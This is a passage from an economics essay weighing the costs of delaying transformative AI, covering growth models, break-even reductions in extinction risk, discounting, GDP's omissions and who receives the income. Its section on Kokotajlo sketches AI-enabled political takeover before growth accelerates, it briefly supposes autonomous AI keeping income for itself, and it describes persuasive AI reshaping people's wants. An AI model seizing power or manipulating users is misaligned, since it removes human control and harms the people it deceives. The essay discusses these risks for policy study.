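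This gives defenders of progress a reply, but one that weakens the case for some kinds of progress. Suppose that advancing everything by a year would change the value of the future by −1, and that the moral and institutional part would contribute +2. If the effects add up, advancing the rest would contribute −3. Ord points out that nuclear weapons, climate change and large-scale resource depletion became possible only through technological, economic and scientific progress. The argument may therefore favour speeding up moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying the kinds of progress economists usually measure.

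The main practical difficulty is telling helpful progress from harmful progress in advance. Early nuclear physicists could have guessed that their research might lead to large explosives, but learned only later that it would produce weapons able to destroy cities. Discoveries in one field also help researchers in others. Some sceptics accept differential progress in principle but think planners could rarely manage it outside a few clear cases, such as banning certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

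This distinction is especially important for AI because courts, regulators and safety researchers would not automatically be a year further ahead if transformative AI arrived a year earlier. They would have less time to prepare, so Ord's formula for advancing everything together doesn't give the value of faster AI. The change would be closer to a uniform advancement if AI also improved government, defence and moral judgment as quickly as it improved technology. Whether it would is an empirical question that can't be answered with growth models that describe all technology with a single number.

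Christiano applied his argument to AI. He called faster AI progress "a huge boon for this generation's welfare", but thought it was probably more important to understand where AI is going and how it will develop. That understanding could make a bad outcome less likely, whereas faster progress mostly makes AI arrive sooner. He also ranked better decision-making above other productivity gains, such as automation. On this view, an AI system that helps officials forecast dangers could be worth more than one that raises productivity equally through automation.

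A pause can also change the order of events. If companies stop training more powerful models for a year while other people continue to work on safety, security and law, those people have an extra year before more powerful models arrive. But if safety research goes much faster once more advanced systems exist, as Bostrom assumes in his 2026 model, the pause also delays that faster research, and its effect is closer to delaying everything by a year.

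## What a year's delay costs on different growth paths

If transformative AI arrives a year late, people lose some of the income it would have brought, and how much they lose depends on how AI affects growth. Economists have built models in which growth stays near 2 percent, settles at a higher rate, accelerates without limit, or falls. A year's delay costs less than 2 percent of a single year's income on some of these paths, but makes everyone about a sixth poorer forever on others.

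### What each path requires

Growth could stay near 2 percent even as AI takes over more work. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that needs many different tasks, where machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Workers move into the tasks that are left, so each gets more labour, and output grows at a steady rate. Automation may have worked roughly like this for a long time, and AI might continue that pattern.

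Growth changes radically once machines can do everything that workers do, including building more machines. In the simplest case, output is

Y = AK + BL

Labour still adds to output but no longer limits it. A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is 0.3 and people reinvest two-thirds of output, the stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year before wear and tear, even without new inventions, and output soon grows almost as fast. If the machines also improve, so that A rises by 2 percent a year, growth would climb from 20 to 40 percent in about 35 years.

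Land and minerals could hold this back, because machines can't build more of them. Suppose that natural resources always receive a fixed share of income. Growth then settles at

growth rate = rate of technical progress / share of income that goes to factors people can't accumulate

Today those factors are mainly workers, who receive about two-thirds of income, so technical progress of 1.3 percent a year supports growth of 2 percent. If machines replaced workers and only resources remained fixed, earning 5 percent of income, the same technical progress would support growth of about 27 percent. Growth would be much slower if production needed resources in strict proportion to output. Trammell and Korinek think this is unlikely to limit growth soon, since resources earn less than 5 percent of income and people use less than a five-thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight.

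AI might also automate research while people remain essential in production. The effect then depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Trammell and Korinek write the growth of technology as proportional to

(research effort)^λ / (level of technology)^β

One estimate of λ/β for the US economy as a whole is about one-third. If so, each time technology doubles, it takes eight times as much research effort to keep it growing at the same pace. But doubling technology only doubles the output that pays for research. Automated research would therefore bring a burst of growth that fades unless the population grows. The burst could still be large. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

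If λ exceeded β, each advance would enable more research than the next one required, and growth would explode. Past progress in computer chips implies a ratio of λ to β of about 5, and estimates for software are also above 1. But these industries may have borrowed ideas from others, which would make their own research look more productive than it was. Automated researchers might also need data that only the wider economy can generate.

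AI could even slow growth. Companies pay for research because they expect to profit from an invention until a rival overtakes it. In one model that Trammell and Korinek review, AI speeds up only one of two stages of innovation. Rivals then overtake each invention sooner, so companies expect less profit and cut research investment enough to lower growth.

### The case for explosive growth

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined whether world output might grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100, which would double it in less than three years. He points out that even 2 percent growth is recent. World growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

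His explanation is a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, and growth stopped accelerating. AI systems that could replace workers and researchers would restore the loop, because people could spend extra output on more AI systems.

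Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, show that this argument needs only weak assumptions. If AI automates both production and research, and ideas become harder to find at the rate estimated for the US economy, growth explodes as long as doubling the number of machines raises output by more than about 60 percent. Even without technical progress, building more AI workers can produce growth of 30 percent a year if a fifth of output is invested and an AI worker as productive as the average American costs $15,000 to build. The $15,000 comes from a rough estimate of how much computation the brain performs, so it could be wrong by a large factor.

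Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not this century. They report that Davidson's estimate was 30 percent, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. All three warn against confidence, and Davidson also considers stagnation plausible, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers. In the survey of economists he cites, every respondent was at least 90 percent confident that average growth per person would stay below 5 percent until 2100. However, the respondents weren't prompted to think about AI, so the survey is weaker evidence against explosive growth than it seems.

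### The case for modest gains

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from the jobs AI can already help with. If AI mainly makes existing tasks cheaper, then

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

For example, if AI cuts costs by 15 percent in tasks that make up 4 percent of the economy, productivity rises by 0.6 percent. Acemoglu uses published estimates of both quantities and finds a productivity gain of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he expects GDP to be 1.1 to 1.6 percent higher at the end of that decade. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075.

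These are sensible ways to value a tool that makes some tasks cheaper. But they can't rule out explosive growth, because they leave out AI that replaces workers and researchers across the economy, which is what would cause it.

Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, takes that possibility seriously but expects it to take a long time. He sees production as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time analysing data and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the analysis instant, the laboratory works at most twice as fast. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly, the limit would be tenfold. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people's productivity has not risen by nearly as much.

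In a preliminary draft of *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if Americans had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers, so the gain came from moving tasks to machines. In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace, but income becomes infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry did.

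So even in the work of the economists who emphasise weak links most, these links postpone an explosion until machines can do nearly everything, but don't rule it out. In *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist reads Jones's essay as a reason to expect modest effects for a decade or two, despite rapid progress in AI.

### What delay costs on each path

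The loss from a year's delay is easiest to calculate on the modest path. Suppose AI would raise GDP by 1.6 percent, in equal steps over ten years, and add nothing more. If the process starts a year late, people are 0.16 percent poorer each year for about ten years and lose nothing afterwards. The total loss is 1.6 percent of one year's income.

The loss is far larger if AI raises the growth rate permanently. Let growth be g₀ before AI arrives and g₁ afterwards. A delay of D years replaces D years of fast growth with D years of slow growth, so at every later date income is multiplied by

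e^(−(g₁ − g₀)D)

If growth rises from 2 to 5 percent, a year's delay leaves people about 3 percent poorer for ever. If it rises from 2 to 20 percent, they are about 16 percent poorer for ever. (The formula treats growth as continuous. If income grew once a year, the losses would be 2.9 and 15 percent.)

A ceiling on income makes the loss finite. Suppose income grows 20 percent a year until people are 100 times as rich as today, which takes 23 years. A year's delay makes them about 16 percent poorer along the way, and they reach the ceiling about eleven months late. With log utility and no discounting, the total loss is 4.1 units of welfare per person. If a year of life today is worth 6 units, as in Jones's models, the loss equals about eight months of life at today's standard of living.

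In some models, income reaches infinity on a particular date. A delay moves the date, but welfare under log utility is infinite either way, so the difference is undefined. The same problem can arise even if income stays finite. If the growth rate itself rises by 1 percent a year or more, and time preference is 1 percent, future utility grows at least as fast as the planner discounts it, so total welfare is again infinite. With curvature η = 2, however, utility in Jones's calibration cannot exceed 7. A year's delay then reduces utility by at most one unit, the difference between 7 and today's 6.

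In practice, nobody expects infinite income. Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who use such models generally expect them to stop matching reality before they reach infinity, perhaps because growth nears some upper limit. He adds that AI systems that improve their successors can reach infinite ability in finite time only if the time per round of improvement shrinks toward zero. If each round takes a fixed time, abilities might still grow faster than exponentially, but they would always be finite. The path with a ceiling is therefore a more useful guide to the cost of delay than the infinite path, though nobody knows how high the ceiling would be.

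### How much safety would justify a year's delay

A planner who delays AI to make it safer needs to know how much safer it must become to justify the delay. This example uses round numbers for illustration, not published estimates. Assume log utility, a time preference of 1 percent a year and yearly utility of 6 when AI arrives. Launching AI carries a small, one-off risk of extinction and permanently raises growth from 2 percent to g₁.

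A year's delay lowers utility by g₁ − g₀ in every later year. Added up over the whole future with discounting, the loss is

(g₁ − g₀) / 0.01

Extinction would destroy the whole future, which is worth

6 / 0.01 + g₁ / 0.01²

The delay breaks even if it reduces the probability of extinction by the first amount divided by the second:

(g₁ − g₀) / (6 + g₁ / 0.01)

At 5 percent growth, a year's delay loses 3 units of value and the future is worth 1,100, so the delay must reduce extinction risk by about 0.27 percentage points to be justified. At 20 percent growth, the delay loses 18 units and the future is worth 2,600, so the required reduction is about 0.69 points. The loss from delay is six times as large, but the required reduction is only about two and a half times as large, because faster growth also makes extinction a greater loss.

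| Growth after arrival | Later income lost through a year's delay | Break-even fall in risk, log utility | Break-even fall in risk, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.06 points | 0.02 points |
| 5% | 3.0% | 0.27 points | 0.07 points |
| 10% | 7.7% | 0.50 points | 0.11 points |
| 20% | 16.5% | 0.69 points | 0.12 points |
| 30% | 24.4% | 0.78 points | 0.13 points |

The break-even under log utility never exceeds 1 point, however fast growth becomes. At very high growth rates, almost all the value of the future comes from the growth that AI brings. A year's delay postpones that value by a year, so a planner with 1 percent time preference discounts it by 1 percent. With η = 2, the limit is 0.14 points, because people soon have nearly all the welfare that income can give them.

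Time preference therefore matters more than the growth rate. If the rate of time preference is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the break-evens under log utility fall to 0.05 points for 5 percent growth and 0.09 points for 20 percent growth. A ceiling on income also lowers the break-evens. If 20 percent growth stops once people are 100 times as rich, the break-even falls from 0.69 to 0.37 points.

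The assumed utility of 6 matches Jones's original calibration. In his later paper on safety spending, Jones keeps the same value of life but assumes higher consumption of $56,000 a year, which lowers the utility to about 4.5. That would raise the break-evens to 0.32 points for 5 percent growth and 0.73 points for 20 percent. At the top of the US health department's range, $1.5 million, a year of life is worth about 27 years of consumption, and the break-evens fall to 0.09 and 0.38 points. Uncertainty about the value of life changes the break-evens about as much as uncertainty about growth does.

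The formula slightly overstates the loss from delay when the launch is very dangerous, because only survivors enjoy the faster growth and waiting gives everyone another year of life before the launch. If the risk starts at 10 percent, a year's delay breaks even under log utility when it lowers the risk by 0.19 percentage points for 5 percent growth, or 0.60 points for 20 percent growth.

Suppose a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk starts at 10 percent, waiting a year reduces it by one percentage point, which is enough to justify the delay on every path in the table. If the risk starts at 1 percent, waiting reduces it by only 0.1 percentage points. That is close to break-even with η = 2, but far too little with log utility unless AI barely raises growth. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore often depends more on the starting risk than on whether AI will bring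 10 or 30 percent growth.

On the modest path, by contrast, a year's delay gives up almost nothing. If AI only ever raises GDP by 1.6 percent, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 50,000 is enough to make a year's delay worthwhile. Such an AI may still be dangerous. Jones argues that weak links may bring the dangers forward even as they postpone the benefits. An AI that is superhuman at programming can't speed up the whole economy while other tasks hold it back, but someone could use it to attack the financial system. Yet Trammell and Korinek observe that worried and unworried people alike use AI's capacity for growth as a rough measure of how much damage it could do.

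If the risk comes at launch but growth doesn't rise to 20 percent until twenty years later, the break-even under log utility barely changes, falling from 0.69 to 0.65 points. With η = 2 it falls from 0.12 to 0.07 points, because people would already be much richer by the time growth took off. Later benefits therefore strengthen the case for waiting, especially for planners who think extra income loses value quickly as people get richer.

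### Which path the evidence supports

Trammell and Korinek list several signs that should precede explosive growth driven by machines, including a rising growth rate and a rapidly rising share of computers in the capital stock. Neither had appeared in national statistics up to 2025. They caution that explosive growth that begins with automated research might give very little warning in such data, so the absence of these signs is better evidence about the present than about the next decade.

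AI research itself is a better place to look for early signs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (September 2026) asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could now keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computers. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that 1 percent more research effort makes AI algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, which adds 0.065 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, that gain must in turn raise research effort by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent per index point.

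The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. If the true gain were twofold, the figure would be about 4 percent per point.

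The threshold is uncertain too. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimated from the engineers' reports. Faster growth in research inputs would raise it again, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that a self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of better models on research is growing, and they don't rule out such an acceleration soon.

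Even if AI research did accelerate, economic growth might not. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise output generally. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. Many other jobs depend on data that companies don't have, or on judgments that take years to test. If only narrow capabilities accelerated, AI could produce remarkable software and proofs while economic growth stayed close to its old rate.

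Recent evidence fits this distinction. Cunningham and colleagues report that the amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds to the company's software rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and executives may not notice small gains, but a gap this large suggests that programming was not the main limit on most firms' productivity.

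Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes measuring that gap field by field. In his model, AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks hold back progress. Software and cancer treatment could therefore follow very different paths with the same AI. Inferring a growth rate from progress in coding would probably overstate the income lost to a delay, at least in the early years.

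Some economists also use interest rates as evidence of expected growth. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, and lenders must offer them higher returns. With log utility and time preference of 0.5 percent, the earlier discount rule, r = ρ + ηg, implies an interest rate of 2.5 percent if expected growth is 2 percent, and 20.5 percent if it is 20 percent. Freeman and Groom's rate of about 2 percent, which they checked against bond yields, is hard to reconcile with a widespread expectation of near-term explosive growth.

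An expected catastrophe should raise interest rates too, since people who may not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. Low rates therefore suggest that most investors expect neither explosive growth nor extinction soon, but investors have no experience of either event. Rates could also stay low if investors expected most of the gains to go to other people, because their own consumption would then grow slowly. A planner can reasonably put more weight on the slower growth paths when rates are low, but low rates are little help in estimating the risk of extinction, on which the case for a delay mostly depends.

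## What output and discount rates fail to measure

Even if we knew how fast AI would make the economy grow, we would still need to estimate what that growth was worth. Economists usually do this with output and a discount rate. Critics object that neither measures what people would gain or lose, partly because the usual approximations fail for very large changes and partly because output leaves so much out.

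### When the gain changes the discount rate

The discount rule, r = ρ + ηg, works only for small changes to a settled growth path. Transformative AI would change g, so the paths with and without it would have different discount rates.

Suppose time preference is 1 percent a year, utility is logarithmic and consumption starts at 1. Over ten years, consumption grows continuously at 2 percent a year without AI or 20 percent a year with it. By year ten it reaches 1.22 without AI and 7.39 with it, a gain of 6.17.

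| How we value the year-ten gain | Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Along the slow path | 3% | 4.6 |
| Along the fast path | 21% | 0.8 |
| By comparing utility directly | 1%, time preference only | 1.6 |

An extra pound does much more good when consumption is 1.22 than when it is 7.39, and the gain raises consumption from the first level to the second. Discounting the gain at the slow path's rate overstates its value, because every pound is counted as if consumption were still 1.22. Using the fast path's rate understates it, because every pound is counted as if consumption were already 7.39. Comparing utility avoids both mistakes. The difference between log 7.39 and log 1.22 is 1.8, or 1.6 after adjusting for time preference.

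That 1.6 is an amount of welfare. For small sums, one unit of consumption today adds one unit of welfare, which lets us compare the 1.6 with amounts of consumption. This one-to-one conversion does not hold for large sums. A single payment today would have to equal 4.1 years of consumption to add 1.6 units of welfare, but people would pay at most 80 percent of one year's consumption in advance for the same gain. A change this large therefore has no single correct price, even when everyone agrees on how much welfare it adds.

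The error is smaller for a one-year delay than for doing without AI altogether, because a delay is a much smaller change. In the example, a delay lowers consumption in year ten from 7.39 to 6.17, and the true welfare loss is 0.16. The estimated loss is 0.15 using the discount rate from the path without the delay and 0.18 using the rate from the path with it. But an analyst who kept the slow path's 3 percent rate would get 0.90, more than five times the true loss. An analysis of timing therefore needs a discount rate from a path that already includes AI.

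Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, study the same problem for projects large enough to shift a whole economy's growth path. With log utility, ordinary discounting overstates the value of a modest one-off gain in consumption by roughly half the proportional gain, or about 5 percent for a 10 percent gain. There is no error if utility is linear in consumption.

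To see whether such errors matter, Dietz and Hepburn used DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate, to evaluate a worldwide programme that would hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. With time preference of 1 percent and a curvature of 0.5, discounting understated the programme's value by $25 trillion, or about 30 percent. This is partly because they express the true value as a single payment today, which has to be disproportionately large when the gain is large. With log utility, the programme was slightly beneficial, but discounting along two of the three growth paths they tried made it look harmful. They caution against putting much confidence in values so close to zero.

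The other example is a hydroelectric dam in Laos whose construction cost about a tenth of the country's yearly consumption. For curvatures between 3 and 3.75, ordinary discounting gave the wrong answer along one growth path or the other.

Dietz and Hepburn's remedy is to compare total welfare directly, not to abandon cost-benefit analysis. They see "little excuse" for not doing so with climate models, which already contain everything the calculation needs. Jones's AI models use this approach, and the break-even figures for a year's delay are calculated the same way. The objection therefore applies to people who scale up Clancy's small gain to the size of transformative AI, or who discount AI's benefits at the Treasury's standard rate.

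### Disasters that dominate the total

Comparing expected welfare can also go wrong if a disaster is possible and nobody knows how likely it is. Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the worst outcomes can then dominate the calculation.

Past data provide much less evidence about extreme outcomes than about ordinary ones. Someone estimating from limited data how widely outcomes vary should therefore give extreme outcomes more probability than a bell curve would. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as the disaster gets worse. Meanwhile, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises very fast as people approach destitution. Weitzman multiplied the probability of each outcome by the value of an extra unit of consumption in that outcome, and found that the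 sum over all outcomes was infinite. He called this the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that people should give up almost everything today to guarantee a little more consumption in the future.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman assumed that people die if consumption falls below some level D, and he tied D to the value of a statistical life. With η = 2 and today's consumption set to 1,

D = 1 / (1 + λ)

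where λ is the value of a life in years of consumption. If λ is 100, a rough figure for one person, D is about 1 percent of today's consumption. Weitzman thought the right figure for the survival of civilisation might be much higher. If λ is 1,000, D falls to 0.1 percent, and an extra unit of consumption for people at that level counts about a hundred times as much as before. The answer is no longer infinite, but it depends on a number that nobody knows.

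William Nordhaus, who developed the DICE model, thought the theorem needed very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that a fat tail isn't enough. Utility must also fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and fast enough to outweigh the falling probability. If the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to c^k, expected utility stays finite as long as

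η < k + 2

With η = 2, it is finite for any positive k. Nordhaus also finds it unrealistic to assume that zero consumption is infinitely bad, because a society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact.

His other reply, that the dismal theorem does not model policy, is more useful for questions about AI. A terrible outcome matters to a decision only if the decision can change it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to asteroid policy. Similarly, a huge expected loss from AI is a reason to delay only if delay would reduce the loss.

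Weitzman later called the theorem a limiting result, valuable mainly as a "warning flag" that analysts should take extreme outcomes seriously. Nordhaus agreed that such outcomes are sometimes extremely important but didn't think anyone had shown that they dominate climate policy. According to the philosopher Corey Dethier, the two disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities policymakers should consider. That disagreement is harder to settle for AI because there is less evidence. Weitzman could start from 22 published studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, whereas Jones made up his figure for the yearly risk of extinction.

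Growth models of AI avoid infinite losses by giving extinction a utility of zero, but they can still give badly wrong values for catastrophes that leave survivors. In Jones's calibration with η = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or roughly $6,000 a year. A collapse that left everyone with a tenth of that average would therefore count as worse than extinction, as would the present lives of many people in poor countries. Jones fitted the function to what Americans will pay to stay alive, so there is no reason to trust it at incomes so far below theirs.

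### What GDP leaves out

Growth forecasts usually concern GDP, which adds up what an economy produces, mostly at market prices. People consume only part of this output. On the path where they reinvest two-thirds of it in more machines, for example, they consume the remaining third. GDP also leaves out benefits and harms that nobody buys or sells.

Measures of real growth handle new products poorly because statisticians compare the prices of the same goods at different dates, and a new product has no earlier price. The blog post *Macroeconomics of AI?* quotes Tyler Cowen making this objection to Acemoglu's modest estimates of AI's effects. Before a product exists, its price is in effect infinite, so its arrival can be worth much more to people than a small saving on something they already buy. Cowen adds that the size of the benefit depends on how good the substitutes are. For example, the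 first treatment for a disease is worth far more than another brand of painkiller.

Free services are even harder to count. Suppose a family would pay £30 a month for an AI tutor but gets it for free. This benefit isn't included in GDP, and GDP falls if the family stops paying a human tutor. GDP also counts spending on medical treatment but not the years of life it adds. If a cheap pill replaced an expensive operation, GDP could fall even as people became healthier.

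GDP can also rise when people become worse off. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* Acemoglu's warning that cost savings aren't the same as welfare gains. Acemoglu also argues that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may do more harm than good. Companies pay for this work, so it adds to GDP, but it harms the people they manipulate. MIT Sloan's summary of his paper also mentions more sophisticated security threats. If companies spend more on defending their computers as a result, GDP rises even though nobody is safer than before.

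*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, reports Acemoglu's estimate that manipulative tasks might raise GDP by 2 percent while lowering welfare by 0.72 percent. The essay objects that he took these harms from studies of social media without showing that AI would be similar, and that he gave no reason to expect harmful new tasks to outweigh useful ones. He left new tasks out of his final productivity estimate. His figures are therefore weak evidence about AI, but they illustrate how GDP could rise while welfare falls.

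O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, go further and argue that GDP growth is the wrong goal for AI. They cite a systematic review in which studies were most positive about AI's effects on income, cognitive abilities and health, and most negative about its effects on inequality, social relationships and employment. The review counts opinions and doesn't measure the size of any effect, but if it is right about their direction, GDP captures income, one of the main benefits, much better than the main harms.

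They also say that once people's needs are met, more income does little for their wellbeing. A growth model can express this with a highly curved utility function, which makes delay easier to justify. They expect explosive growth to do catastrophic environmental damage, because people usually respond to more efficient production by consuming more. A model would have to account for that damage separately.

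Economists know about these omissions and have ways to value much of what GDP leaves out. Clancy and Jones, for example, both counted longer lives as well as income. An analyst can also ask people what they would pay for a free service, or subtract the cost of pollution. The omissions are a reason not to use GDP as a measure of welfare, but they don't undermine welfare economics.

### Decisive events before growth speeds up

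GDP may also be a poor guide to when AI matters most. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that world output could accelerate only after a "point of no return", when people have lost most of their ability to reduce AI's dangers. More capable AI would cause both events, but they might require different capabilities, and one might take much longer than the other to follow.

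AI could shift political power before it adds much to output, partly because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run can't replace millions of office workers, but it could guide a political faction to power. Companies also have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms to raise world growth, which could take years. A political or military takeover might be quicker, and Kokotajlo notes that Cortés needed only two years to conquer Mexico. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves, in which case it would add little to output however powerful it was.

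He finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy and accepts that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years after it. His argument shows that the two dates could be far apart, but not which is likely to come first.

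Growth models can account for this if the modeller sets the date of the danger separately, as in the earlier calculation where the risk came twenty years before fast growth. It would be a mistake to infer that date from a GDP forecast, or to wait until growth had visibly risen before deciding whether to delay AI, since the decision might make no difference by then.

### Who receives the income

Most of these models contain a representative consumer, an imaginary person who earns the average wage and owns an average share of the machines. Real ownership is far more concentrated. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reports US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything.

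The ability to work is spread much more evenly than ownership of computers and robots, since everyone has one brain. If AI can do every essential task, Growiec and colleagues expect computers and robots to become the scarcest input, and their owners' share of income to rise towards 100 percent. In a country that doesn't own the AI it uses, much of this income would go abroad. Output would rise, but the people who live there wouldn't receive that income, just as they wouldn't if autonomous AI systems kept it for themselves.

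Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, because the average wage equals output per worker multiplied by that share. If output per worker doubles and labour's share falls from 60 to 40 percent, wages rise by a third. If the share falls to 20 percent, wages fall by a third. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) describes this as a race between productivity and displacement, and in its main calibration the productivity effect is larger.

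*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) similarly estimates that further automation in the United States would raise average wages, although wages could fall in some sectors and inequality would grow. Labour's share there fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, but it is unclear how much of that decline machines caused. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites evidence that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and firms' profit margins.

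Average wages become misleading when automation is nearly complete. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats a job as fully automated only when machines can do all of its core tasks. Suppose that every job has ten core tasks and that automation reaches tasks at random. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, 65 percent of jobs still need a person. When they can do 99 percent, only 10 percent of jobs do. Average pay in the remaining jobs might not fall much even as total labour income collapsed, because so few people would still have jobs.

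With log utility, the welfare lost through a year's delay depends on the average of people's growth rates, not on the growth of average income. Suppose everyone starts with the same income, and AI raises income growth to 20 percent for a tenth of the population but leaves it at 2 percent for everyone else. GDP growth approaches 20 percent as the fast-growing incomes come to make up almost all of the total, but the average of people's growth rates stays at 3.8 percent. On the assumptions behind the earlier break-even figures, a year's delay would then break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.18 percentage points, rather than 0.69. If the other nine-tenths had no growth at all, the average would be 2 percent, the same as without AI, and delay would cause no loss of welfare.

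Economists also have a standard remedy for this, which is to give more weight to gains for people with lower incomes. With log utility, an extra pound counts twice as much for someone with half the income. *Climate change and the re-evaluation of cost-benefit analysis* reports that much of the recent literature on climate change argues for such weights. But to use them for AI, analysts would need to forecast who will own the machines and who will still have a job, which models with a representative consumer can't do.

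The forecast also depends on what governments do. Growiec and colleagues think the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are ones that share out income from capital. For example, governments could give everyone a stake in computers and robots, or tax capital to pay for a basic income. The loss from delay would be close to what a representative-consumer model implies if governments adopted such a policy, but could be far lower if they didn't. Two people who agree about growth and risk might therefore still disagree about a delay because they expect different policies.

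### A different theory of value

Ruan, who works at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, doubts that better accounting is enough. She argues that abundant machine intelligence could break several rough links that economists have been able to rely on. Output would no longer depend on human work, and prices would be a poorer measure of social benefit, since an extremely useful digital service might cost almost nothing. People might also get more of what they want without being better off.

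She proposes to define value as what something adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The definition would also take account of who benefits and of environmental limits. GDP and prices would remain as partial evidence, but no amount of extra consumption could make up for a policy that pushed people's health or control over their own lives below a critical threshold.

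Policymakers can't yet use the proposal to decide whether to delay AI by a year, because Ruan deliberately gives no equations and leaves measurement to later work. Economists could also reply that their own framework can accommodate most of what she wants. They can add health or autonomy to the utility function and have the social planner reject any policy that crosses a threshold.

Her point about wants is harder to account for in a growth model. When economists value a year of life or a free service by what people will pay, they take people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. AI systems that persuade and personalise can change those choices. If a system made people crave whatever it supplied, they would pay more for it, and its measured benefit would rise even if their lives got worse. Comparing utilities directly doesn't solve this problem, because economists estimate the utility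 function largely from people's choices too.

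## Whether delay raises or lowers the total risk

The break-even figures for a year's delay show how far the risk of extinction would have to fall to make up for the lost income, but not whether it would fall at all. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but it also keeps people exposed for longer to dangers that better technology might remove. If the longer exposure raises the risk more than the research lowers it, a delay reduces income and makes catastrophe more likely.

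### The danger of standing still

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that a society that stops progressing is not perfectly safe, because some dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, already exist. Economists who weigh growth against existential risk often assume otherwise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that progress can lower the risk by bringing technological solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

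In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. The total hazard H is the sum, over all levels, of the yearly hazard at each level times the years people spend there. Faster progress reduces the years spent at each level but does not change the yearly hazards.

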